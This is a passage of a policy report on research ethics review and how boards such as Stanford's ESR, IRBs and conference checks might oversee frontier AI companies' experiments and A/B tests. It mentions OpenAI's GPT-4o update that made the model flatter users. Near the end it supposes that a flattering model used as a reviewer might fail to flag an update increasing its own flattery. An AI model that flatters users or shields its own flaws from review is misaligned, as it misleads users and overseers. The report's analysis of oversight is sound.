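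Requiring all five to agree is stricter than the Common Rule, under which a majority can approve a study. But the five were all Facebook employees, and their expertise included communications as well as law, ethics and policy. A communications expert may be good at predicting which experiments will embarrass the company without being good at predicting which will hurt someone. The process also depended heavily on the research lead. A lead might have sent the emotional contagion study to the committee because moods are personal, or approved it as a routine change to the News Feed.

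Outsiders could read about the procedure but could not check the committee's decisions. Jackman did not say how many proposals the committee had received, changed or rejected, or when researchers had to ask users for consent.

Microsoft's research division started its own ethics review programme in 2013, and *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes a submission system designed for the division's web researchers. The programme considered effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals, and this approach influenced a more ambitious review at Stanford University.

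### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began with an email from the philosopher Debra Satz to the computer scientist Michael Bernstein about their rejected grant application. Bernstein recalled in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that Satz had remarked that ethics boards focus on risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. They and two colleagues designed the ESR to cover risks to society.

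Most AI research at Stanford did not need an ethics board's approval, so the founders looked for another way to make researchers take part. Researchers usually need money, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs grant competitions. The institute agreed to withhold each grant until the researchers had completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the steps:

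1. Researchers submit a statement of one to several pages with their application. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will design the project to reduce them.
2. The institute judges the applications on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from a different field. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5.
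4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most. It clears some projects and asks other researchers to respond to its comments.
5. The panel's chairs discuss changes with those researchers. The first comments are anonymous, so that panel members do not damage relations with their colleagues.
6. The panel recommends whether to release the money, and the institute makes the final decision.

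The panel soon had to change its instructions because researchers were naming a risk and then arguing that it was unlikely. The panel then required them to say what they would do about the risk.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from ten of the 35 seeking small ones. It eventually supported all 41. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the researchers fixed every serious problem or the panel was reluctant to turn down a colleague.

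One of the large projects was to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also warned that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity.

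The panel got less from a team that wanted to detect stress in people at work. An oppressive employer could use the technology to monitor staff. The team eventually promised to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper about the project. That does little to stop a company from copying the sensor without the protections.

### How good is the evidence from Stanford?

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the first figure, 37–77%.

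The 100% figure overstates the researchers' enthusiasm. Among those whom the panel had not asked to respond, 37% would take part again only if they had to. The survey also left out the six large projects, all of which had to answer the panel's concerns.

"Influenced" could mean anything from an extra sentence to a new research question. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change they had made, and another was considering rebuilding a whole project around privacy. Six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later, while five saw no change in their design. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few had applied for the grants partly because the review was included. Some may also have been polite about a process run by colleagues who might judge their next proposal, although the interviewers came from outside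 the panel and the funding programme.

The panel's written comments are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory or politeness. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. Outsiders from other fields therefore noticed things that the researchers had missed or left out, but this does not prove that the finished research was safer. Stanford could test that by giving a random selection of proposals a full review, then asking experts to compare the results without knowing which proposals had received one.

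One medical researcher complained that the panel raised concerns without helping to decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks. A board reviewing a frontier model would have to make that decision.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. In one case, researchers whose tool would predict whether new chemicals were toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists and found the existing guidance inadequate. They returned to the ESR for help, and it began developing a framework for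 preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Stanford HAI does not say how many proposals failed the review or compare the projects with similar unreviewed ones. But the scheme has lasted. Stanford University advertised for a researcher to work on it in 2026–27 (*Technology Ethics & Policy Rising Scholars*).

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make other resources conditional on a review, such as new interns or permanent staff. For a frontier AI developer, the obvious choice is computing power. If a team could not get the chips for a large training run until a board approved the run, it would have a strong reason to discuss risks early. However, executives could still release the chips against the board's advice, just as Stanford's institute can still release the money.

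### What conferences ask of authors

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which can reject papers that do not meet their ethical rules. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and ethics experts reviewed papers that technical reviewers had flagged. Other conferences and journals adopted similar checks, according to *Atomist or holist*. Because these checks come at the end of a project, they cannot prevent a harmful experiment.

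Authors also assess their own research. The NeurIPS checklist asks whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the conference's code of ethics. *HELICS*, a paper on generating synthetic human genomes, answers yes and notes that it discusses misuse and incomplete privacy protection. This is useful to readers, but few authors would answer no when they want a conference to accept their paper.

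Grant applicants have a similar incentive. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that funders' forms tend to emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to volunteer harms. In one experiment, nanoscience researchers had to list risks with their grant applications, and most focused on fairly minor ones such as laboratory safety. Similarly, of the 35 statements Stanford's panel received for small grants, 14 discussed matters an ordinary ethics board would handle, such as participants' consent and data security.

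Conferences differ in how far they rely on ethics boards. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) compares their rules. Under the 2023 NeurIPS code, authors were to follow their institution's procedures for research with people. If there was no formal process, they could use an informal equivalent, such as a review by peers. A company's researchers could therefore apparently comply by asking colleagues. The computer security conference USENIX Security was stricter for 2025. Every paper had to discuss ethics, and the conference could reject a paper that had not addressed possible harms, even if the science was good. Approval by an ethics board was not enough, because such boards may not understand security research.

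McKee found that papers with human participants reported ethics review far more often at NeurIPS than at AAAI. The gap in reported consent was nearly as wide, at 43.8% against 2.6%. NeurIPS introduced a checklist with a question about ethics-board approval in 2021, the first year McKee covered, which could explain part of the difference. However, the two conferences may also attract different kinds of study, and the checklist may have led authors to report reviews that they would have gone through anyway.

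Even some specialists still fail to mention ethics review in their papers. At FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, reviewers and the researchers supervising them flagged 45 papers for ethical concerns, most often because a study with human subjects did not mention review by an ethics committee. The organisers examined each flagged paper, and some authors then cleared up the problem.

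Like medical journals, conferences have no hold over a frontier developer that announces its models on its own website.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's report and Oxford's reforms

University committees are also trying to adapt to AI. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions and interviews with eight experts. It found that many committee members were unpaid and had too little time or training to assess AI projects. Committees also usually reviewed a project once, before it began, although many harms become apparent only later. The delay between research and use can be very short, and companies were selling text-to-image software less than a year after the initial research.

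Corporate committees tended to have more resources but were also more secretive. Many did not publish their procedures or decisions, and they bound outside experts with strict confidentiality agreements. In extreme cases, this secrecy made the companies' own research partners suspicious. The institute recommended reviewing high-risk projects at several stages, for example when researchers collect data and before they publish. It also wanted committees to include the views of people the research would affect. A UK funding programme for responsible AI adopted the recommendations, according to UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*.

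The University of Oxford used the report when it began to revise its review of AI research in 2023. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop in March 2024 for researchers and members of the university's ethics committees. Participants generally agreed that existing principles and procedures were a good basis for AI research. Some feared that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk, even one that only used a model to turn research findings into art.

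They also worried that AI changes so quickly that the best technique for a study might be different by the time the study starts. The workshop therefore recommended trying a "rolling review" of projects that are likely to change a lot. It also proposed a register of AI studies and a panel of specialists to advise the committees. By late 2025 Oxford was setting up both and monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. Companies that update their models several times a year could learn a lot from a trial of rolling review, but Oxford has so far described only plans.

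Oxford found it harder to decide how a committee should judge a project's effects on society or its energy use. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and the bodies that approve new technologies may be better placed to judge these. Stanford's experience supports the point about funders, since its panel gets its influence from a grant programme. But a frontier company gets its money from investors and customers, who could also demand a review, though most of them want new models soon.

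### Who could review a frontier company?

A frontier developer could have its work reviewed by its own committee, an outside board that it pays, a university or a state body. These reviewers differ in what they can see, what they know, whom they depend on and whether they can reject the work.

| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Power to say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Potentially everything, including unreleased models | Strong on the company's models, often weaker on social effects | Members may depend on the company for pay, shares or promotion | Whatever the company grants, unless a law or agreement protects it |
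| Paid outside board | Whatever the contract allows | The company can recruit from any field | The board may want the company to keep paying it | Binding only if the contract says so |
| University | Little, unless its staff work on the project | Broad, but with less experience of the newest models | Companies may fund its research and hire its graduates | Only over its own staff, students and funds |
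| State body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Depends on whether it can attract people whom companies also want | Officials may want to help a national industry or use its models themselves | Can bind every company under its jurisdiction |

An internal committee has the best access, but colleagues can ignore it or go around it. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users despite doubts from its Model Behavior team. Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a safety board that was supposed to approve certain releases. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without first getting the board's approval.

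OpenAI later created a stronger committee, the Safety and Security Committee, which is led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter and can halt the release of a model. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments to preserve that power when OpenAI restructured its business. Those commitments make the committee harder to abolish than an ordinary internal team. But its members come from OpenAI's own board of directors, and outsiders cannot read its decisions as they could a court's. Anthropic instead gave the right to elect a majority of its directors to a trust whose members own no shares in the company. The trustees can influence who runs Anthropic, but they do not approve each model.

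An outside board can be fragile, as Google's was. In March 2019 the company announced an advisory council of eight outsiders to consider subjects such as facial recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met. The council would have had no power to stop a project, and because Google alone had chosen its members, it had little public support when the dispute began.

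In 2022 a majority of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, the company announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the plan. The resignations worked because they attracted publicity, but board members can resign only once.

A company can give outsiders more security than Google or Axon did. Facebook funded its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, through a separate trust and promised to obey the board's decisions on individual posts. A similar trust could pay for an AI review board, so its members would not have to worry about their next contract. But Facebook chose which decisions would bind it, and few companies would voluntarily let outsiders block their most important product.

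Universities can offer a wide range of expertise. Stanford's panel has included anthropologists, historians, philosophers and doctors as well as computer scientists. But a university controls only its own part of a joint project. Facebook could have run its experiment even if Cornell had forbidden its researchers to help design it. Professors may also be reluctant to offend a company that gives them data or computing power, just as Stanford's panel members worried about offending colleagues.

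Only a state body could forbid an experiment by a company that had not agreed to be bound by a reviewer's decisions. Governments have recruited people able to examine frontier models for their testing institutes, although most of these institutes still need developers' cooperation. A state reviewer could be too lenient if ministers wanted their country's companies to win, or too strict if officials expected blame for every accident but no credit for useful products. Publishing its reasons and allowing appeals would help with both problems.

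A government could use outside boards instead of employing all the reviewers itself. It could choose the board for each company, give that board a legal right to see the models and test results, and collect the fees. The company would still pay for the review, as drug companies do when they use commercial ethics boards, but it could not pick a lenient reviewer or dismiss one that said no.

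## How well does ethics review work, and what does it cost?

Ethics boards have reviewed medical research for more than half a century, but nobody knows how much harm they have prevented. Researchers have mostly studied how boards work, how long they take and how often they disagree. A government that copied the system for AI would accept some known drawbacks for benefits that nobody has measured.

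### What researchers have measured

A 2011 systematic review by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found 43 studies of American ethics boards. The studies mainly described the boards' structure, procedures and disagreements, and did not establish whether review made participants safer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites this review in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) as one of four that point to a lack of validated measures of how well boards protect people. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) covered nearly 200 papers. About half examined boards' structures and protocols, and 28% examined how long review took. Only 13% compared boards' work with existing standards or laws, and meeting those standards does not show that a board makes participants safer.

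Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions to learn what boards discuss. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, although the Common Rule requires this comparison. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address how to reduce it. Members may have considered these points while reading the protocol and seen no need to raise them. Still, a board that spent most of its time on consent forms would do little for chatbot users, who rarely read what they agree to.

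Boards also have to judge whether a study can answer its question, because a badly designed study exposes people to risk for nothing. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the written guidance of boards at 35 American institutions for relevant keywords. Nearly all of it mentioned study design, but only 53% mentioned ways to reduce bias, such as blinding. Just 10% mentioned controlling for confounders, which are other factors that could explain a result. Experienced members may not need written guidance on these subjects, but a board without scientific skills could easily have missed the flaw in OpenAI's A/B tests of its flattering GPT-4o update, which failed because they measured the wrong outcomes.

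### How differently boards judge the same study

England's Health Research Authority oversees 67 ethics committees and sometimes sends the same application to many of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes of two such exercises. In one, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Six rejected it and nine asked for changes or more information. Together they raised 130 different issues, only eight of which came up in more than half of the committees. In the other exercise, five of 20 committees rejected a study of sleeping boxes for babies who share a bed with their parents.

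In these exercises, the committees could not question the researchers, which may have increased the disagreement. In a more realistic test, a team planning a real trial with premature babies asked 12 committees to approve it. The trial would compare two widely used practices around blood transfusion, and babies would take part unless their parents opted out. After an exchange of letters, nine committees approved the trial and three refused because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

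Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because thoughtful people differ about opt-out consent. But a company that could choose its board could exploit the disagreement. If each board had a 75% chance of approving a test, as in the trial with premature babies, and boards decided independently, a company that tried a second board after a refusal would get approval 94% of the time. An AI law would need to stop companies from doing this, or at least make them tell the second board what the first one decided.

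### The fictitious device

GAO investigators tested the American system by submitting a protocol for a fake study to three commercial boards, which review studies for a fee. Kutz's testimony to Congress, *Human Subjects Research* (2009), describes how they invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant risk.

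Two of the boards saw the problems. An employee of one called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board thought the device was "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously after minor edits. It did not check the investigators' claim that the FDA had cleared the device, which a search of the agency's online database would have shown to be false. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified this board as Colorado's Coast IRB, which later closed.

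Three boards are too few to show how often boards fail, and GAO had picked these three because they seemed to require little initial paperwork. But a careless or dishonest company could choose a board in the same way.

The investigators also created a fake board, with a mailbox as its office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. The research was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates, so the fake board could have let it begin without registering with any federal agency. An AI company that pays for its own A/B tests is in the same position. A law that required such companies to use an ethics board would achieve little unless it also set standards for the boards and required inspections of them.

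### Commercial boards and rare inspections

Commercial boards have become much more important since that investigation. According to GAO, they reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Their number fell over the same period, partly because private equity investors bought and merged them. Some policymakers fear that boards paid per review will put revenue before safety. FDA inspectors found serious violations in 7% of their inspections of independent boards, which are mostly commercial, compared with 4% of all inspections. This only weakly supports the fear, because the most common problems in the FDA's warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures.

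Federal inspectors visit few boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for research that HHS funds, completed only 88 in the whole period. Of these, 29 were routine, and in about half of those, inspectors found that the board had broken the rules. With so few inspections, they cannot tell whether the boards they didn't visit are any better.

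GAO recommended that HHS look for ways to measure whether boards protect people. By December 2025, HHS had consulted experts but adopted no new measures, and OHRP said staff cuts were slowing its work on choosing which boards to inspect. The FDA planned to inspect high-volume independent boards at least once every five years.

### What review costs

Delay is the easiest drawback of ethics review to measure. Researchers who wanted to study the genetics of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needed approval in many European countries. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that nine countries took more than a month. If these had been as quick as the rest, the study would have gained a combined 74 months of recruitment across different places in its first two years. One country did not let any of its citizens take part.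 *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that was delayed by six to eight months.

Ethics review is most burdensome for studies at many sites. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) concluded that review clearly imposes a burden, but that there was too little evidence to estimate its size, except that review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome for research at several centres. An AI company might therefore face only short delays if it dealt with one board, but could wait for years if it needed approval in every country where it had users, as the Declaration of Helsinki requires for medical research.

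Review can also stop people from studying something that works. More than 100 intensive care units in Michigan adopted a programme that used a checklist of simple steps, such as washing hands, to prevent catheter infections. American Medical News (2008) reported that the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter days to zero in three months. Foubister, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, reported that the project's leader, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University, had submitted the project to the university's ethics board before starting. But after someone complained about the published study, OHRP decided in November 2007 that the project had broken the rules on human research.

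The researchers had to stop collecting follow-up data, and the hospitals were unsure what they could still do. In The New York Times, the surgeon Atul Gawande called the decision "bizarre and dangerous". According to *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* (2008), OHRP answered that it had never prohibited hospitals from using the checklist to improve care. Its rules applied to research on whether the checklist worked.

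OHRP closed the case in February 2008 because the hospitals were by then using the checklist only to treat patients. OHRP also told the university in a letter that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent (OHRP, 2008). OHRP's acting director said in a news release that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity" (OHRP).

If so, proper review would have burdened the project very little, and confusion about which rules applied caused most of the damage. But under OHRP's answer, a hospital could also introduce the checklist without ethics review, as long as nobody researched whether it saved lives.

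### The critics and the defenders

The law professor Carl Schneider argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that better staff or training would not fix ethics boards. In his view, research rarely does serious harm, boards decide without clear rules or proper accountability, and patients die while useful studies wait. He would abolish the system. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials imposed rules designed for medicine on interviews and surveys without understanding the social sciences. Extending the same rules to software could repeat that mistake.

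Simon Whitney, a doctor who wrote *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), wants to reform the boards. In a comment that the blog Astral Codex Ten published after reviewing his book, he calls ethics review "a largely data-free zone". No national database records how many abusive proposals boards have turned down, and he knows of no board that keeps count. He also argues that large drug companies cope well because they have standard procedures that boards accept, while scientists with little or no funding get stuck. AI review could have the same effect, because OpenAI could hire a department to deal with it but a start-up or a university laboratory could not.

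Researchers who commented on the same blog had very different experiences. A surgeon gave up on a study that needed a 3-millimetre skin sample from an incision already made for another operation, because the board required a six-page consent form to be read aloud to each patient. Another researcher had never had a study rejected and had received a waiver of consent every time. A third described a hospital whose board took six months longer than most to approve a liver study. The doctor in charge there then ignored patients' liver tests, and when the hospital reported this, the board only acknowledged the report. Blog commenters are not a representative sample, but review of the liver study was both slow and ineffective.

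Defenders of ethics boards reply that a board can prevent harm without rejecting anything. Researchers who expect a review may drop a dangerous plan or improve it before they apply. The researcher whose studies had never been rejected suggested that this might be why. Prevented injuries leave no record, and universities, sponsors and research staff also protect participants, so it is hard to isolate the board's contribution. University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* points out that researchers have hardly studied the benefits of review, though they have studied its burdens thoroughly. The published evidence may therefore make boards look worse than they are.

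Ethics review also has benefits that are easy to overlook. People who did paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website told the same blog that academics sometimes refused to pay them without good reason. Amazon did not mediate, but contacting the researcher's ethics board often settled the dispute. The workers who label data for AI companies usually have no such board to contact.

These replies explain why good evidence is missing, but they don't show that boards work. GAO suggested one way to get better evidence, which is to send boards mock protocols and see whether they notice the main ethical problems. Its investigators had already done roughly this with three boards in 2009. A regulator could do the same for AI on a larger scale, for example by submitting a plan to test a companion chatbot that has no way to detect users under 18 and counting how many boards object.

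### The company that tests and the company that doesn't

The Michigan case illustrates the objection to ethics review that matters most for AI. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and each has developed a warmer version of its chatbot that makes one user in 1,000 seriously dependent. The first company gives the new version to 1% of its users for a month and measures dependence. It harms about 1,000 people, discovers the problem and drops the version. The second company gives its new version to everyone and measures nothing. It harms about 100,000 people and may never find out. If the law requires ethics review only for experiments, the first company needs a board's approval and the second does not.

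Medicine avoids this problem with new drugs, because a company cannot sell a drug without testing it. But it has the same problem when doctors choose between treatments already in use. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites randomly assigned premature babies to a higher or a lower range of oxygen levels. Both ranges were within professional guidelines, so a doctor could have used either without asking an ethics board. Fewer babies in the lower range had an eye disease that can cause blindness, but significantly more died. The American Academy of Pediatrics changed its guidelines as a result.

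According to GAO, OHRP then investigated the trial's lead university and found that the consent forms had left out foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. Parents deserved to know about those risks. But parents whose babies received the same oxygen levels outside the trial were not entitled to a research consent form, and without the trial, doctors might have kept using the more dangerous range.

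A legislature could remove this incentive by making review depend on what a company changes and how many people the change affects, whether or not the company compares versions. A company that started with a small group and measured harm could then get a faster decision than one that wanted to release to everyone at once. Reviewers would need power over releases, which ethics boards have never had.

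### Do people object to experiments?

Public opinion may also discourage companies from testing. In 2019 the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who had defended Facebook's emotional contagion study, published research with colleagues on how people judge experiments. One of their scenarios resembled the Michigan programme. In it, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions, and can print them on every doctor's badge, hang them on posters, or randomly try both and keep the one that works better. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) reports that people consistently rated the experiment as less appropriate than either the badge or the poster. They also rated it less appropriate for a doctor to randomise patients between drug A and drug B for a year than to give all of them either drug.

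Each participant judged only one of the three options. This resembles ordinary life, where people hear that a company has changed something or run an experiment, but seldom hear about the alternatives. But the design makes it hard to tell why the experiment scored badly. Suppose half the participants would rate the badge 5 out of 5 and the poster 3, and the other half the reverse. Each policy then averages 4. If people judge an experiment by whichever part they like less, everyone gives it 3. The experiment scores a point lower than either policy, even though nobody dislikes experiments as such.

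In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) criticised Meyer's statistical analysis. They tested seven of the nine scenarios and argued that correcting the analysis removed the effect in all seven. They think the experiment should be compared with the policy that each person likes least. This explanation works well for badges and posters but less well for the two drugs, since people who know nothing about either drug have no reason to prefer one.

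In *Critical Condition*, the same three researchers report six studies of their own about companies. When people accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they objected to the experiment too, but less strongly than to the policy itself.

A team led by Nina Mazar reproduced Meyer's original result but did not find the effect consistently in six modified versions, and concluded that it was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mazar's team had changed several things about the scenarios, for instance by using six measures of people's opinions instead of one.

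Both designs are useful for AI because they measure different things. Meyer's results suggest that a company that announces a test can expect more criticism, whatever the reason, than one that quietly gives either version to everyone. *Critical Condition* suggests that the company can avoid much of this criticism by leaving out any version that people would reject as a general policy. Many people would have objected if Facebook had hidden happy posts from all its users, so it is unsurprising that they objected when it hid them from some. However, a board could not rely on popularity alone, because survey respondents' acceptance of some experiments without consent does not mean that the participants in a real experiment have consented.

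### Ten thousand tests a year

An English ethics committee considers about six studies at each monthly four-hour meeting, or 72 a year. If an AI company ran 10,000 A/B tests a year, it would need about 139 such committees to review them all, twice as many as the Health Research Authority has for the whole of England. American institutions oversee far fewer than 10,000 studies a year. In 2009, the average institution oversaw 851 new and continuing protocols and the median one about 306, according to figures from an accreditation body in Relias Media's *Data driven*.

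Most A/B tests carry very little risk, so a company could sort them into tiers like those of the Common Rule. Suppose it ran 10,000 tests a year, and a trained employee cleared 90% after a quick check, a single experienced reviewer examined 9%, and the full board considered 1%. The board would have 100 tests a year, which two English ethics committees could handle. The experienced reviewer would have 900, which would be roughly one full-time job if each took two hours.

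Quick clearance can make useful experiments cheap. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, completed ten randomised tests in a year for $350,000, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*. The hospital system found, for example, that changing a few sentences in telephone scripts could shorten calls and increase appointments.

A risky test could end up in the wrong tier. If only 1% of the 9,000 tests in the lowest tier were risky, 90 would not get proper review, nearly as many as the board examined. The GPT-4o update might well have been one of them. OHRP already advises against letting researchers decide whether their own studies are exempt, and a company could follow the same rule. It could also have outsiders audit a random sample. Checking 450 of the 9,000 tests would give them about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the risky ones.

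Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, propose a three-stage system for reviewing AI in healthcare. It matches the review to how far along a project is and how much it could affect people, because developers work in repeated cycles and the risks of AI can affect many more people than the study's participants. For a chatbot, this might mean a light review when developers analyse old conversations, a fuller one when they recruit volunteers, and the fullest before millions of people use it.

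Language models could do some of the work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest adapting a model to each board by giving it the board's policies and past decisions. It could check applications for missing information and point out when the board had treated a similar study differently. People would still make the difficult judgements and the final decisions. In an early experiment they describe, each of four models identified several ethical problems in seven case studies, but the models also missed some important ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so they would probably do better now.

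Some problems would remain even with better models. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that board members will think less carefully about a study if they believe the software has already assessed it. A model that learns from a board's past decisions may also repeat the board's mistakes more consistently. Using software to gather information is less risky than using it to recommend a decision, and board members seem to want help with gathering information. In *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, a survey of American board chairs about early trials in neurology, 77% said that a program summarising the published evidence on a treatment's risks and benefits would be mostly or very helpful.

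An AI company would have a further conflict of interest if it used its own model as the reviewer. A model that flatters people might fail to flag an update that makes it flatter them more. A regulator could require a model from a different developer and test it with mock protocols containing known faults. A human board would need years to review hundreds of these protocols, but a model could review them in a day, so the regulator could measure how many faults the model missed before relying on it.
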